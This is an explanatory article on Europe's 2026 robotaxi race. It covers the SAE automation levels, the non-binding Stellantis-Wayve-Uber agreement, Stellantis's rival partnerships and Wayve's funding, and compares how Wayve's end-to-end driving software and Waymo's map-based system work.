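# Europe's robotaxi race in 2026 and where Wayve and Stellantis stand

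## What was Europe's robotaxi race in mid-2026?

In the summer of 2026, about a dozen companies were trying to start robotaxi services in European cities. A robotaxi is a car for hire driven by software, whether or not a person still sits in the driver's seat. Newspapers treated the effort as a race and most often named Waymo, the self-driving subsidiary of Google's parent company, Alphabet; Wayve, a London start-up founded in 2017 that writes driving software for other companies' cars; and Volkswagen, which works on robotaxis through its subsidiary MOIA. Baidu, a Chinese technology group, was also coming to London. The ride-hailing company Uber had partnered with several of the contenders, and in June Stellantis, the carmaker that owns Peugeot, Fiat and Jeep, made a non-binding agreement with Wayve and Uber to explore robotaxis together.

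Europe was starting later than China and the United States, where robotaxi fleets more than doubled in 2025 to 8,000 vehicles, according to an International Energy Agency count cited in the AFP article *Europe opening up to self-driving taxis* (7 June 2026). The first European trial began in Zagreb in April 2026, with about ten cars. The consultancy BCG expects three million robotaxis worldwide by 2035, but only 120,000 of them in Europe.

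Who was ahead within Europe is hard to tell from that summer's headlines, because "Level 4" and "launch" each covered several quite different situations.

### Who is driving?

Engineers classify driving systems using the scale in SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). It runs from Level 0, no automation, to Level 5, automation wherever a competent human could drive. A system's level depends on how its designers divided two duties between person and machine, not on how well it drives. The first duty is driving, which includes watching the road and reacting to it. The second is what SAE calls the fallback, which means responding when something breaks or when the car meets conditions the system wasn't designed for.

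On a wet evening, a robotaxi might leave a side street, cross some junctions, crawl along a dual carriageway in heavy traffic and pass roadworks. Shortly before the destination, a sensor might fail.

*Levels of Automation*, from the American road-safety regulator NHTSA, summarises the driver's role in a Level 2 system as "You drive, you monitor." With a typical system, the driver handles side streets and junctions by hand. On a dual carriageway, the car keeps its lane and its distance, but the driver still has to watch the road because the system cannot recognise every hazard. If a worker steps out at roadworks and the car fails to brake, the driver has to intervene. The driver also remains responsible if a sensor fails.

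Level 2++ systems do more of the driving, but the driver remains responsible. In May 2026 Stellantis and Wayve used the label for a hands-free system, planned for North America in 2028, that is meant to drive from door to door on highways and city streets. On the wet evening's trip, it would handle the junctions as well as the dual carriageway. The driver would still have to watch the road throughout and be ready to take control (Claims Journal, 2026). The plus signs are an industry convention that SAE doesn't recognise. SAE rejects fractional and qualified levels because they blur who does what, and on its scale this system is Level 2.

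At Level 3, the duty moves from the driver to the system for part of the trip. SAE's example is a system for slow, stop-and-go motorway traffic. During the jam, the system does all the driving and the driver may look away. When the jam clears or a sensor fails, the system signals the driver to take over, and the driver has to respond. A driver who has dozed off is still formally the fallback, but in practice the car may stop in its lane with its hazard lights on.

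At Level 4, nobody in the car has either duty, and everyone may sleep, provided the trip stays inside the operating area, meaning the streets, hours and weather for which the system has approval. The car handles junctions, traffic jams and roadworks. It also handles a sensor failure, for instance by pulling onto the hard shoulder, switching on the hazard lights and calling for roadside help.

A Level 4 car can still have someone in the driver's seat, because SAE International bases the level on what the maker intends the finished product to do. A Level 4 system on a test car stays Level 4 even while a test driver supervises it and steps in. A system that sometimes needs a remote human for the fallback is only Level 3, even with nobody at the wheel. Outsiders can't check the label, because according to SAE no set of tests could conclusively establish a system's level.

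"Level 4" in a press release therefore describes a design goal. For a passenger in 2026, it was more useful to know whether the car carried a safety operator, a trained person in the driver's seat who watches the software and can take over. A ride is supervised if a safety operator is on board and driverless if nobody is in the driver's seat.

### What "launch" could mean

Companies introduce driverless rides in stages, and Waymo's approach is a fair guide. According to EVwire, Waymo usually enters a city with a small, human-supervised fleet that maps the streets and trains the system for months or even years before employees, and then the public, can ride. It followed this pattern in London. *Waymo starts autonomous drive testing in London* (Leggett, 2026) reports that manual driving began there in December 2025. Trained local drivers covered tens of thousands of miles, and Waymo used the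 results to train its software in a simulated London. In April 2026, the software began driving on the real streets with specialists behind the wheel.

A robotaxi rollout starts with an announcement, followed by mapping and manual driving (Wayve says it can do without city-by-city maps). Next come self-driving tests with a safety operator, then supervised rides, perhaps for staff or invited residents first, and finally driverless rides. Companies can start charging fares at different stages, so a commercial service is not necessarily driverless. Hervé de Tréglodé, a French specialist, told AFP that American and Chinese companies roll out in a neighbourhood, remove the safety driver and then begin commercial service. Wayve and Uber planned to begin commercial service in London with the safety operator still in the car.

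People used "launch" for nearly every rung:

- AutoTechInsight's *Uber and Autobrains partner to launch Level 4 robotaxi program in Munich* concerns an announcement. Uber and Autobrains, an Israeli AI company, made it on 1 June at a conference in Taipei.
- Behind the headline of Euronews' *After Uber, Waymo to launch the EU's first robotaxis in Munich* (2026), from 26 August, was a plan that starts with mapping. Holzer, in *Waymo Begins Robotaxi Test Rides in Munich*, gives the later steps as tests with safety drivers, driverless operation and, in late 2027, commercial service. Zagreb is also in the EU and by then had had robotaxis for more than four months.
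- MOIA (2026) announced the launch of a "passenger test operation" in Hamburg on 15 July. These were free, supervised rides for selected residents.
- Uber announced on 3 September that it and Wayve had launched in London. Ordinary Uber customers could now get a Wayve car, with a safety operator in it.

Against these, Waymo (2025) had set itself a much harder target: London rides "with no human behind the wheel" in 2026.

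### Four jobs in one taxi service

A robotaxi service involves four jobs: building the car, writing the software that drives it, operating the fleet, and running the booking platform. The fleet operator charges, cleans, repairs and stores the cars. The booking platform is the app and marketplace that match riders with cars. An ordinary minicab firm doesn't need the driving software because it uses licensed human drivers. One company can do several of these jobs, and the European projects divided them differently.

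Waymo does the most work itself. In London it supplies the software and takes bookings through its own app, with Moove as its partner for fleet operations. Its London publicity shows a Jaguar I-PACE. Wayve supplies only the software. Its London cars are Ford Mustang Mach-Es. Uber owns and operates the fleet and brings in the customers, according to The Next Web's *Uber opens a London waitlist for Wayve robotaxis*.

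In Hamburg, MOIA combines Volkswagen's electric ID. Buzz van with a self-driving system from Mobileye, a supplier outside the Volkswagen group. MOIA provides the vehicles and takes bookings in its app for a publicly funded project led by Hochbahn, the city's transit company. It wants to move from this role to selling the whole package to public and private fleet operators. A standalone robotaxi service is not part of its business model, according to The Next Web's *Volkswagen enters the robotaxi race with a shared shuttle service in Hamburg*.

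The June agreement between Stellantis, Wayve and Uber covers three of the four roles. Stellantis would build the cars, Wayve would write the software and Uber would supply the riders. Stellantis (2026) did not name a separate fleet operator, a city or a date in its announcement.

The race had few clear sides, because Uber and Stellantis both had partners besides Wayve. Uber was working with Wayve in London, with the Chinese developer Pony.ai and the Croatian start-up Verne in Zagreb, with China's WeRide in Madrid, and with Autobrains and the Chinese company Momenta in Munich. Stellantis had planned a test with Pony.ai in Luxembourg, and its agreement with Wayve and Uber leaves each company free to work with others. If Wayve fell behind, Uber could still do well in robotaxis, and so in principle could Stellantis. Wayve would have nothing else to rely on, because it contributes only the driving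 software.

### How the press told it

The Star's *Race for robotaxi market arrives in London*, an AFP report of 24 June 2026, described Wayve and Uber racing to beat Waymo in London. Wayve would offer the city's first commercial rides that summer, and Waymo could follow soon after. Baidu, with the ride-hailing company Lyft, would start testing there within weeks and open its service later in the year. Kaity Fischer, who runs business development at Wayve, said that London has twenty times as much road construction as San Francisco. Steve McNamara, the head of London's taxi association, said that robotaxis wait for a completely clear road before pulling out and will end up as a tourist attraction.

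In the Euronews article *The challenges companies face to launch robotaxis in Europe*, Lahiri wrote on 24 July that BMW, Volkswagen and Mercedes-Benz were struggling while robotaxis already ran in Beijing, Wuhan, Shenzhen, Guangzhou and Shanghai, in some places around the clock. Lahiri attributed Europe's delay to cautious regulators, compulsory safety monitors, expensive hardware and good public transport. China had state support, cheaper parts and more willing passengers.

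The two accounts are compatible because AFP was writing about software companies in London and Lahiri mostly about carmakers. Both are vague about whether anyone was in the driver's seat. AFP mentioned an operator for Wayve's first rides but not for Waymo, whose London cars had carried specialists behind the wheel since April. AFP's reporter also described riding in a Wayve car without mentioning whether anyone was at the wheel. Fischer described passengers going back to their phones after three minutes, but the article doesn't identify them, and the public could not ride for another ten weeks.

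The gap is more misleading in the Euronews article. Lahiri noted that German rules require safety monitors during public tests, but didn't say that the Hamburg vans carried them or who, if anyone, sat at the wheel in China. Hamburg had supervised rides in a handful of vans while Wuhan already had driverless taxis, but a reader would think the two services differed only in size.

Some of Lahiri's other evidence is about cars sold to private buyers, so it shows little about taxi fleets. BMW paused a Level 3 feature in its cars, and buyers balked at paying for limited automation. Lahiri also offered the partnership between Volkswagen and Uber as background to Europe's troubles, but AutoTechInsight's *MOIA America and Uber begin testing autonomous ID. Buzz robo-taxis* reports that the partnership is testing in Los Angeles.

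Other outlets were even less precise. In May, *VW's autonomous future* (Schäfer, 2026), from the German broadcaster DW, called the Hamburg tests "fully driverless", though MOIA still had a safety operator in every van when it opened its service two months later. The June report *Uber and Wayve set to launch first UK robotaxis in summer* described a commercial deployment in London as a first for Europe, although Zagreb's cars had already been operating for two months.

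### The position at the end of July 2026

London had the most contenders but no public rides yet. Uber had opened an interest list in June, and City AM's *Uber and Wayve open waitlist for London robotaxis* reported that the start depended on regulatory approval. AutoTechInsight's *Wayve and Uber advance autonomous ride services in London* reported that more than 100,000 people joined the list before the rides began, and that Transport for London licensed several of Wayve's Mustangs as private hire vehicles, the British class for pre-booked cars. In Hamburg, MOIA had up to five vans on the road and was increasing the number to ten. AFP's report on the cars in Zagreb described a general European rule that a safety driver must be on board. Waymo had registered a German company but had not yet announced its plans for Munich.

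| Company | Partner | City | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pony.ai | Verne, Uber | Zagreb | About ten cars running since 8 April; safety driver required, according to AFP in June |
| MOIA (Volkswagen) | Mobileye, Hochbahn | Hamburg | Free supervised rides for selected residents since 15 July |
| Waymo | Moove | London | Self-driving tests with specialists at the wheel |
| Wayve | Uber | London | Road tests; interest list open, no public rides |
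| Baidu | Lyft | London | Tests announced in June |
| Momenta | Uber | Munich | Plan announced |
| Autobrains | Uber | Munich | Plan announced |
| WeRide | Uber | Madrid | Test announced |
| Pony.ai | Stellantis | Luxembourg | Test announced |
| Stellantis | Wayve, Uber | None named | Non-binding agreement |

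## What have Stellantis, Wayve and Uber agreed to do?

On 17 June 2026 Stellantis, Wayve and Uber announced a memorandum of understanding, which sets out what they intend to do together before they negotiate contracts. It is non-binding, so Stellantis doesn't have to build a robotaxi, Wayve doesn't have to license its software, and Uber doesn't have to buy any cars. In the headline of its announcement, Stellantis wrote that the companies were partnering "to Scale Robotaxis Globally", but in the text it described the agreement more accurately, as one to "jointly explore" the idea.

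### What each company would do

Stellantis would design, engineer and manufacture the vehicles, which would leave the factory with sensors and the backup systems needed for driverless use. It would also build them for heavy use, since a taxi may work most of the day while a private car is mostly parked. Wayve's London Mustangs, by contrast, are modified private cars, according to Auto Express' *Stellantis, Uber and Wayve form a driverless taxi dream team*.

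Wayve would supply the AI Driver, its name for the trained neural network that uses sensor data to drive the car. Wayve promises that the network won't depend on city-by-city maps, which matters because the plan covers Europe, North America "and beyond".

Uber would offer the cars to riders through its app and help expand operations to more markets. It is also the most likely fleet operator and already has that role in London. Wayve (2026) described the same division of work for its robotaxis on Uber's network generally in its February funding announcement. If this also applies to the Stellantis cars, Uber will be the carmaker's customer as well as the riders' booking platform.

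All three companies would share the work of vehicle integration, testing, validation and deployment. Integration means connecting Wayve's software to a particular vehicle's sensors, brakes and steering. Validation means collecting enough evidence about the vehicle and software together to justify carrying passengers.

### The contracts still to come

The memorandum is a framework that leaves most of the hard bargaining to later agreements on technology development, licensing, production and vehicle procurement. A licensing contract would have to set what Wayve earns, whether per car, per mile or in some other way. A production contract would have to specify a model, a factory and an annual volume. A procurement contract would have to establish who pays for the vehicles and who bears the loss if they are ready before the software.

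That risk is hard to assign. A carmaker wants firm orders before it commits a production line, but a buyer wants proof that the software works before it orders, and Wayve needs vehicles to produce that proof. A non-binding memorandum lets the companies begin the engineering and postpone deciding who carries the risk.

Stellantis gave no cities, dates, production volumes or prices, which suggests the project was at an early stage. Its announcement includes a legal notice that the planned transactions might never go through, but listed companies routinely attach such warnings to statements about the future, so the notice doesn't indicate particular doubt about Wayve.

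Some coverage made the deal sound firmer than it was. Autocar reported in *Stellantis priming robotaxi-ready versions of One and van platforms* that Stellantis would supply vehicles under the agreement for trials in ten cities, including London, starting in 2026. The announcement mentions London, Tokyo and ten other cities only as places where Wayve and Uber were already planning services under an earlier partnership. On 1 July, Shirouzu wrote in a Reuters report, *Wayve courts automakers with AI driving system that learns like humans*, that Wayve "will deploy its system in robotaxis from Jeep maker Stellantis", although the companies had agreed only to explore this. Auto Express was more careful, noting that the companies had given no recent details of launch timing or production capacity. It also reported that production was not expected to start until 2028, but didn't say who expected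 this.

### What had followed by December 2026

The main follow-up came on 23 October at the Assises du Véhicule Autonome, a conference on self-driving vehicles in Paris. Wayve, Stellantis and the chipmaker Nvidia announced a joint effort with the French government, meant to put self-driving cars on French roads and help them reach the rest of the EU sooner. Popa (2026) reported in *Wayve, Stellantis and Nvidia team up with France on self-driving cars* that they gave no launch date or fleet size and named no cities.

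Uber's part in the plan is a little less clear. The joint announcement named three companies but not Uber, while Kapela (2026), in *Stellantis, Wayve, Nvidia et Uber s’allient pour déployer des véhicules autonomes*, reported from the conference that Uber's network is part of the project. The partners would then be the same as in June, with Nvidia added. Kapela wrote that France had until then seemed left out of Europe's larger robotaxi plans, and that the large Paris market for pre-booked cars and the state's enthusiasm for artificial intelligence attracted the partners. Nourie Boraie, who handles European policy at Wayve, said the company wanted to build something in France that it could repeat elsewhere in the EU.

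Philippe Tabarot, France's transport minister, said the country would adapt its regulations to speed up the introduction of self-driving vehicles while keeping strict requirements on safety and control of data. Local transport partners, whom the companies did not name, are to talk to trade unions and local authorities before any cars arrive.

The October announcement was more specific than the June one about the electronics. Wayve's software is to run with Nvidia's Halos operating system on Hyperion, Nvidia's standard set of computers and sensors, according to Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Stellantis*. The companies still had not named the vehicle or publicly settled the commercial arrangements. Anne-Laure Vincke, head of innovation at Stellantis, told the conference that expansion has to be profitable for the carmaker, the technology supplier and the ride service, and described this as a condition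 still to be met.

The companies appear to have announced no binding contract, no model and no starting date between then and early December.

### What is an L4-Ready Platform?

In the car industry, a platform is the engineering that several models share beneath their different bodies. Stellantis uses the name L4-Ready Platform for versions it has prepared for driverless operation. In 2025 it called them AV-Ready, for "autonomous vehicle", and only the name seems to have changed.

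Preparing a car to drive itself means adding backup systems as well as cameras. If the power steering fails in a Level 2 car, the driver can still turn the wheel by force and stop at the kerb, but a driverless car has to do this by itself. Engineers therefore give it a second means of braking and steering and a second supply of electrical power. This redundancy prevents a single broken part from leaving the car unable to stop.

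Outsiders can't easily judge how far Stellantis has taken this redundancy. *Stellantis and Bolt partner to advance driverless mobility in Europe* (Awan, 2025) describes platforms that combine advanced sensor suites, high-performance computing and "system redundancies". Stellantis was no more precise in June 2026, when it wrote of the safety and redundancy that driverless operation requires. Neither account lists the duplicated brake, steering or power components, or gives the number and type of sensors. "Ready" also describes only the hardware, and a van with duplicated components but no driving software still needs a driver.

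A van is the most likely robotaxi. All of the 2025 plans that named a platform included the K0, Stellantis's medium-sized van, which the company sells under several badges. Van Reviewer's *Stellantis teams with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn on new robotaxi push* (2025) lists the Citroën Dispatch, Peugeot Expert, Fiat Scudo and Vauxhall Vivaro. Taxi passengers would presumably get a version with windows and proper seats, such as the Peugeot e-Traveller that Stellantis and Pony.ai photographed with both their names on the side. Some of the 2025 plans also included STLA Small, a platform for smaller cars.

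By June 2026 it was less certain that the robotaxi would be the small car. Autocar reported that Stellantis had considered robotaxi operators' needs when designing STLA One, a new platform due in 2027, so it could also accommodate self-driving vehicles. Journalists then interpreted the publicity pictures differently. Carscoops' *Uber's Next Robotaxi Could Be A Stellantis Minivan* (2026) suggested a minivan, while Auto Express thought the taxis might be unique models. The memorandum refers only to L4-Ready Platforms, in the plural.

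Stellantis exhibited a robotaxi on such a platform at MOVE 2026, a transport-technology show in London that opened on the day of the memorandum. In its programme for the show, Stellantis (2026) announced that Ned Curic, its chief engineering and technology officer, and Alex Kendall, Wayve's chief executive, would discuss why the future of autonomous driving is "software-agnostic". A software-agnostic vehicle can take driving software from more than one developer. Wayve designs its software to run on many makers' cars, sensors and chips, so either company could replace the other with a different partner.

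### The May deal for private cars

Stellantis and Wayve announced a less ambitious but more definite partnership on 21 May, four weeks before the memorandum. The announcement came alongside Stellantis's Investor Day, according to Claims Journal's *Stellantis, Wayve Target 2028 Driver-Assist Launch* (2026). Wayve's AI Driver is to go into STLA AutoDrive, Stellantis's own driver-assistance platform, to create the Level 2++ system planned for North America in 2028. Stellantis has not said which model will get it first.

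Kendall said in May that the two teams had already got a prototype running, in less than two months. *Stellantis et Wayve* (Tessier, 2026), citing a Reuters account, reports that the companies demonstrated hands-free driving at a technology event in Turin on 9 October, using two development vehicles, a Fiat 500e and a Maserati Grecale. The Fiat is a small electric city car and the Maserati is a luxury SUV, so the demonstration supports Wayve's claim that its software moves easily between vehicles. It is weak evidence about reliability, because the companies staged it themselves.

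In Turin, Stellantis chief executive Antonio Filosa said that hands-free driving will spread only if it becomes affordable, and that he expects the carmaker's production volumes to bring the cost down. He also expects working with technology partners to shorten development, which takes about 24 months at Stellantis. Kendall said that two of the group's brands, Jeep and Maserati, could have different driving styles while using the same AI.

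Stellantis will probably not be the first carmaker to sell Wayve's software to the public. Wayve signed what it calls a definitive production partnership with Nissan in 2025, and Nissan plans to put the system into its Elgrand minivan in Japan in the year ending March 2028. Nissan's technology chief, Eiichi Akashi, told Shirouzu that Wayve's system was the "most advanced" but that it is difficult to see how it makes decisions.

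### How private cars could help the taxis

The May announcement doesn't mention robotaxis, only "a pathway to support higher levels of automation". It is connected to them because Wayve uses the same underlying model for hands-free assistance and driverless operation, so an improvement made for one can carry over to the other. Wayve trains this large model on driving data from more than 70 countries, then derives the software that runs in the car from it.

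Customers' cars could supply much of the data for such improvements. If customers drove ten thousand Jeeps with the system, for example, they would encounter more burst water mains, loose dogs and badly placed traffic cones in a month than a test fleet of fifty cars. Each time a driver took over, the car could record what had just happened, and engineers could add the scene to the training data. Wayve provides carmakers with tools for this kind of learning, and Stellantis expects its system to improve continuously through real-world data. Neither company has said how much of that data Wayve may keep or whether it may use the data for taxis, which a licensing contract would typically settle.

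Sharing some parts with private cars would also make robotaxis cheaper, because Stellantis would pay less for each camera and computer if it bought them for hundreds of thousands of cars. The engineers would already have learned from the private cars how Wayve's software and Stellantis's electronics work together.

But supervised driving cannot establish that a car no longer needs a driver. When the person at the wheel brakes early, nobody learns whether the software would have braked in time. Private cars will also give the software little practice in handling a failed sensor or steering motor without human help, because a Level 2++ system may hand the problem to the driver. Stellantis's first customers will be driving in North America from 2028, so their cars cannot help develop a European robotaxi before then, and at first they will provide little data relevant to Parisian roundabouts.

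### Stellantis's other partners

Kaity Fischer of Wayve called the June memorandum a "strong signal that the industry is converging around Wayve's technology". Stellantis's other agreements make that hard to accept, at least as a description of Stellantis.

Stellantis began with a Chinese developer, Pony.ai. On 17 October 2025 the carmaker announced a non-binding memorandum to put Pony.ai's software into the electric version of the K0 van, with road tests starting in Luxembourg (Stellantis, 2025). *Stellantis and Pony.ai to co-develop and test Level 4 AVs in Europe* (Awan, 2025) described the aim as speeding up the development and deployment of robotaxis in Europe. Stellantis announced nearly the same aim with Wayve eight months later.

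Also in October 2025, Stellantis made a plan with Nvidia, Uber and Foxconn, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer. Stellantis would build the vehicles on its K0 and STLA Small platforms, Nvidia would provide the driving software and computers, Foxconn would help integrate the electronics, and Uber would run the ride-hailing. This too was an agreement to "explore" joint development, Van Reviewer reported.

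Under the 2025 plan, in which Nvidia's software was to drive the cars, Uber said it would start with 5,000 vehicles and that the first would operate in the United States. Auto Express repeated that figure in its article on the June memorandum with Wayve, where a reader could easily take it for the size of the new project. The Wayve memorandum gives no number of vehicles, and the companies have not explained whether it replaces the earlier plan or runs alongside it.

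In December 2025 Stellantis also partnered with Bolt, an Estonian ride-hailing company that competes with Uber. The two agreed to explore Level 4 vehicles for commercial use across Europe, again using the van and the small-car platform. Stellantis's most detailed European plan has since come out of this partnership.

Another plan for France came out on 23 October 2026, the same day as the announcement with Wayve and Nvidia. Stellantis, Bolt and the Métropole du Grand Paris, the authority that covers Paris and 129 surrounding municipalities, want to start a trial service in 2028. According to WebWire's *Métropole du Grand Paris, Bolt and Stellantis, together, aim to bring autonomous*, the trial would begin in up to five municipalities north-west of the city, with an independent evaluation before any expansion. The partners hope to reach about 30 municipalities and to move towards commercial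 operation by 2030. They have named Pony.ai, rather than Wayve, as the potential supplier of the driving software.

The software would run on Nvidia's Hyperion with its Halos safety system, much as Wayve's would. Stellantis could therefore offer similar vans with similar computers to two rival ride-hailing companies, Uber with Wayve's software and Bolt with Pony.ai's.

| Announced | Partners of Stellantis | Driving software | Place and timing |
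|---|---|---|---|
| 17 October 2025 | Pony.ai | Pony.ai | Tests to start in Luxembourg |
| October 2025 | Nvidia, Uber, Foxconn | Nvidia | United States first; 5,000 vehicles to begin with, according to Uber |
| 17 June 2026 | Wayve, Uber | Wayve | Europe, North America "and beyond"; no date |
| 23 October 2026 | Wayve, Nvidia, Uber | Wayve | France, then the wider EU; no date |
| 23 October 2026 | Bolt, Métropole du Grand Paris | Pony.ai, as potential supplier | Up to five municipalities from 2028 |

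The Greater Paris plan is also conditional. The partners have submitted it to ADACities, a European Commission initiative for self-driving transport in cities, and the service would need several approvals. But it has a location, a year and the backing of a public authority, while the Wayve plan for France had only the government's goodwill. If Stellantis vans are carrying passengers around Paris in 2028, they may well be using Pony.ai's software.

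### Who is paying for Wayve's robotaxis?

Wayve's partners in the memorandum are also its shareholders. On 25 February 2026, Wayve announced that it had raised $1.2 billion in a round that valued it at $8.6 billion. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 and the investment firms Eclipse and Balderton led the round. Uber, Nvidia, Microsoft and the carmakers Mercedes-Benz, Nissan and Stellantis also took part.

These overlapping roles give the companies good reasons to help one another. Uber needs driving software that it doesn't have to buy from a competitor, and Stellantis gets an early look at technology it may license. But Uber, Nvidia and Stellantis each own part of Wayve, so their praise for it is not independent. A binding order would be stronger evidence of confidence, because the buyer could lose money if the cars didn't work.

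Besides investing in Wayve's February round, Uber promised more money for robotaxis if Wayve reaches certain milestones. Press reports put the additional sum at $300 million. Wayve's announcement did not include that figure, but it did say that the company had secured $1.5 billion in total, made up of $1.2 billion from the completed round and Uber's additional capital. The American transport outlet TTNews reported that the $300 million was for launching self-driving taxis with Wayve's software, starting in London.

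The condition limits Uber's potential loss, because Uber can keep the $300 million if Wayve's software stalls. The $1.5 billion figure in headlines overstated Wayve's cash in hand because it included that $300 million, which was a fifth of the total and the part tied most closely to robotaxis.

The extra $300 million is for Wayve-powered taxis on Uber's network, which the two companies want to extend to more than ten markets. Wayve could in principle earn it with Fords or Nissans, without Stellantis building anything. Wayve has not published the milestones, so outsiders cannot tell whether the supervised rides that began in London in September released any of the money or whether Uber is waiting for the first ride without a driver.

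## How does Wayve's software drive, and how does it differ from Waymo's?

Wayve trains its AI Driver as a single model that takes in sensor data and produces the path the car should follow. The industry calls this end-to-end driving. When Alex Kendall co-founded Wayve in 2017, most developers used separate programs for recognising objects, locating the car on a map, predicting what other road users would do, and planning the car's path. The planning program largely followed rules that engineers had written.

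Waymo comes from that older tradition, but its cars now depend on large learned models too, so the contrast that news reports often draw between Wayve's AI and Waymo's maps is out of date. The companies still disagree about whether a driverless car also needs a detailed map made in advance and a separate check on the network's proposed path.

### From sensor data to steering

A car with seven or eight cameras, plus radar and lidar, gives the network tens of millions of numbers to process ten times a second, according to Ingenia's *Wayve is scaling self-driving AI around the world*. Most of them describe sky, tarmac and brickwork. The network first reduces them to a much shorter set of numbers, called an internal representation, that keeps what matters for driving, such as where the road is clear and how fast a cyclist is moving.

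Training, rather than an engineer, determines what goes into that representation. In a modular system, one program passes the next a list with entries such as "cyclist, 12 metres ahead, 15 km/h", which a person can read and check. An end-to-end network spreads the same information across thousands of unlabelled numbers, but it can keep useful detail that the list would leave out. For example, a cyclist who glances over one shoulder is probably about to pull out. A list of positions and speeds omits the glance unless an engineer included an entry for it, while an end-to-end network can keep it if it helped to predict good driving during training.

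The network uses this representation to plan a path for the car over the next few seconds. The steering, motor and brakes follow that path for a moment, and then the network plans a new one from fresh data. Passengers in London can watch the planned path on a screen in the car, according to Wayve's launch announcement (2026).

### Training on recorded driving

Much of Wayve's training data comes from its own chauffeurs and safety drivers, and more comes from delivery vans run by Asda, Ocado and DPD. Kendall also named dashcams and carmakers' fleets as sources in Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *How End-to-End Learning Created Autonomous Driving 2.0*. A network learns very little from an hour of empty motorway, so Wayve uses software that groups similar scenes, picks out unusual ones and finds situations that the AI Driver handles badly. Engineers then focus the training on those situations.

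The simplest way to use such recordings is imitation learning. The network receives the recorded sensor data and predicts the human driver's next path. Training software compares this prediction with the path the driver actually took, adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference, and repeats this over a very large amount of driving.

A well-known weakness of learning by imitation is that recordings of competent drivers contain few examples of recovering from mistakes. Such drivers seldom end up half a metre too close to a parked lorry, for example, so a network that drifts there has little to imitate and may drift further.

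Reinforcement learning gets round this by letting the software act and then rewarding or penalising the result. In Wayve's first demonstration, which used this method, the system learned to drive in a day from camera footage, with a safety driver occasionally correcting it. Trained on less than 40 hours of driving that employees had recorded around Cambridge, the company's model could soon drive round the block and respond correctly to traffic lights.

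Developers can let a car learn by trial and error on a quiet road with a person ready to brake, but they need a simulator to teach it about children running out from behind buses. Wayve trains neural networks to serve as that simulator.

### World models

A world model is a network that predicts how a scene will continue, including how it would change if the car acted differently. Wayve put its first world model on the road in 2018. It had only 100,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and simulated a road image of 30 by 3 pixels. Even so, Kendall said the team could train a driving algorithm inside it.

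Its successors are the GAIA series. *GAIA-1* (2023) describes a Wayve model that turns video into coded pieces (tokens) and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word. A second component turns the predictions into realistic video. Engineers can steer the video with text or the car's actions, for example to see what would have happened if the car had braked later.

*GAIA-2* (2025) extended this to several cameras at once, with scenes from Britain, the United States and Germany. The views must be consistent, so a cyclist who leaves the front camera's view must appear in the side camera's view in the right place and on the same bicycle.

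With GAIA-3, Wayve moved from generating scenes to testing the AI Driver with them. *Wayve's GAIA-3 generative world model now available for autonomous driving validation* (James, 2025) reports that Wayve built the model for evaluation because real hazards are rare and unsafe to reproduce. It has 15 billion parameters, roughly twice as many as GAIA-2, and was trained on about ten times more data, according to EVMagz. An engineer can alter a recording of an uneventful drive so that an oncoming car swerves, then see how the AI Driver responds.

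Such a test is reliable only if the simulated road users behave realistically. If GAIA's cyclists are more predictable than London's, the AI Driver could pass in simulation and still fail on the city's streets. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), researchers also don't know how far photorealistic generation improves planning and how far it merely supplies extra training data. Kendall credits world models with some of the AI Driver's better habits, such as edging forward at a turn when the view is blocked and slowing down in fog. He may be right, but a network could also have learned both habits by imitating careful drivers.

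### Sensors and safety checks on Wayve's cars

The Mustangs that Transport for London licensed carry surround cameras and radar, according to *Wayve and Uber receive private hire vehicle licences from Transport for London* (James, 2026). Jürgen Dickmann, an engineer with more than 20 years' experience in automotive radar, described a similar test car near Stuttgart in more detail in *Wayve's Embodied AI in Leonberg* (2025). He found a ring of cameras, radar mainly at the front, and a compact rack of Nvidia computers under the boot floor, but no lidar, a sensor that uses laser beams to measure distances and build a three-dimensional picture.

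Wayve does not object to lidar in principle. It trains its model on data from cars with cameras alone and from cars with radar and lidar, so that carmakers can choose which sensors to use. A Stellantis robotaxi could therefore carry different sensors from the London Mustangs.

Cost is one reason to use few sensors. Wayve claims to have cut the cost of its sensors to between $1,000 and $2,000 a car, according to Autocar's *A ride in UK's first autonomous taxi reveals the future*. Estimates for equipping one of Waymo's Jaguars start at around $30,000, though Waymo has never given a figure. These costs aren't directly comparable, because Waymo's equipment has to support a car with nobody at the wheel, while Wayve's cars have so far had a safety operator.

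Wayve has published less about what stops the network from choosing a dangerous path. Shirouzu reported that the driving engine produces a "safety map" of the traffic around the car and identifies safe paths through it. Vijay Badrinarayanan, Wayve's vice president of AI, argued that pre-programmed safety logic "becomes brittle" in situations its programmers did not foresee, whereas people stay safe by becoming more cautious. Kendall has said that Wayve cannot just add data and hope the errors go away, and needs an architecture that is safe by design while still learning from data. Neither explained whether any software outside the network can overrule it. If the safety map and the path come from the same network, one mistake about the scene could make both wrong.

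### How a Waymo car drives

Waymo starts by making a map. Employees drive sensor-equipped cars down every street so that lidar can record it in three dimensions (Waymo, 2020). The company turns the recording into a map with lane lines, traffic signals, crossings and speed limits, and tests the map before sending it to the fleet. In London, people were driving 24 cars to collect this data, according to Technology Magazine's *Waymo Tackles Complexity in Urban Environments with AI*.

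This kind of map can give the Waymo information that its sensors miss. At a junction, the sensors can detect a car approaching from the side, but the sign facing its driver may be out of view. If the map shows a stop sign there and the other car is coming too fast to stop, the Waymo can react early.

Maps also go out of date, so Waymo's software compares them with live sensor data. When the two differ, the car can reroute and share the change with the rest of the fleet. It can also drive through roadworks that the map doesn't show.

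The Jaguars carry 29 cameras and five lidars as well as radar. Waymo's next generation of sensors, which is going into other vehicles, has 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars, according to Highways News' *Waymo begins fully autonomous operations with sixth-generation Driver*. Waymo (2026) said it combines sensors because they fail in different ways. Grime or glare can obscure a camera's view, but lidar provides its own light and radar works through rain and snow. The cars also have microphones, which can often pick up a siren and its direction before the ambulance is visible.

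### Waymo's learned models

Waymo's software has for years relied on trained AI models, not just a list of if-then rules. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes the Waymo Foundation Model, from which the company derives the software in its cars. One part combines camera, lidar and radar data for fast reactions. Another, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini, interprets unusual scenes from camera images. If a vehicle is burning in the next lane, for example, this part can signal that the car should turn round even if the road ahead is physically clear. A third part uses both results to predict what other road users will do, generate detailed maps and propose paths for the car.

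The model is too large to run in a car, so engineers train a smaller one to reproduce its behaviour, a technique called distillation.

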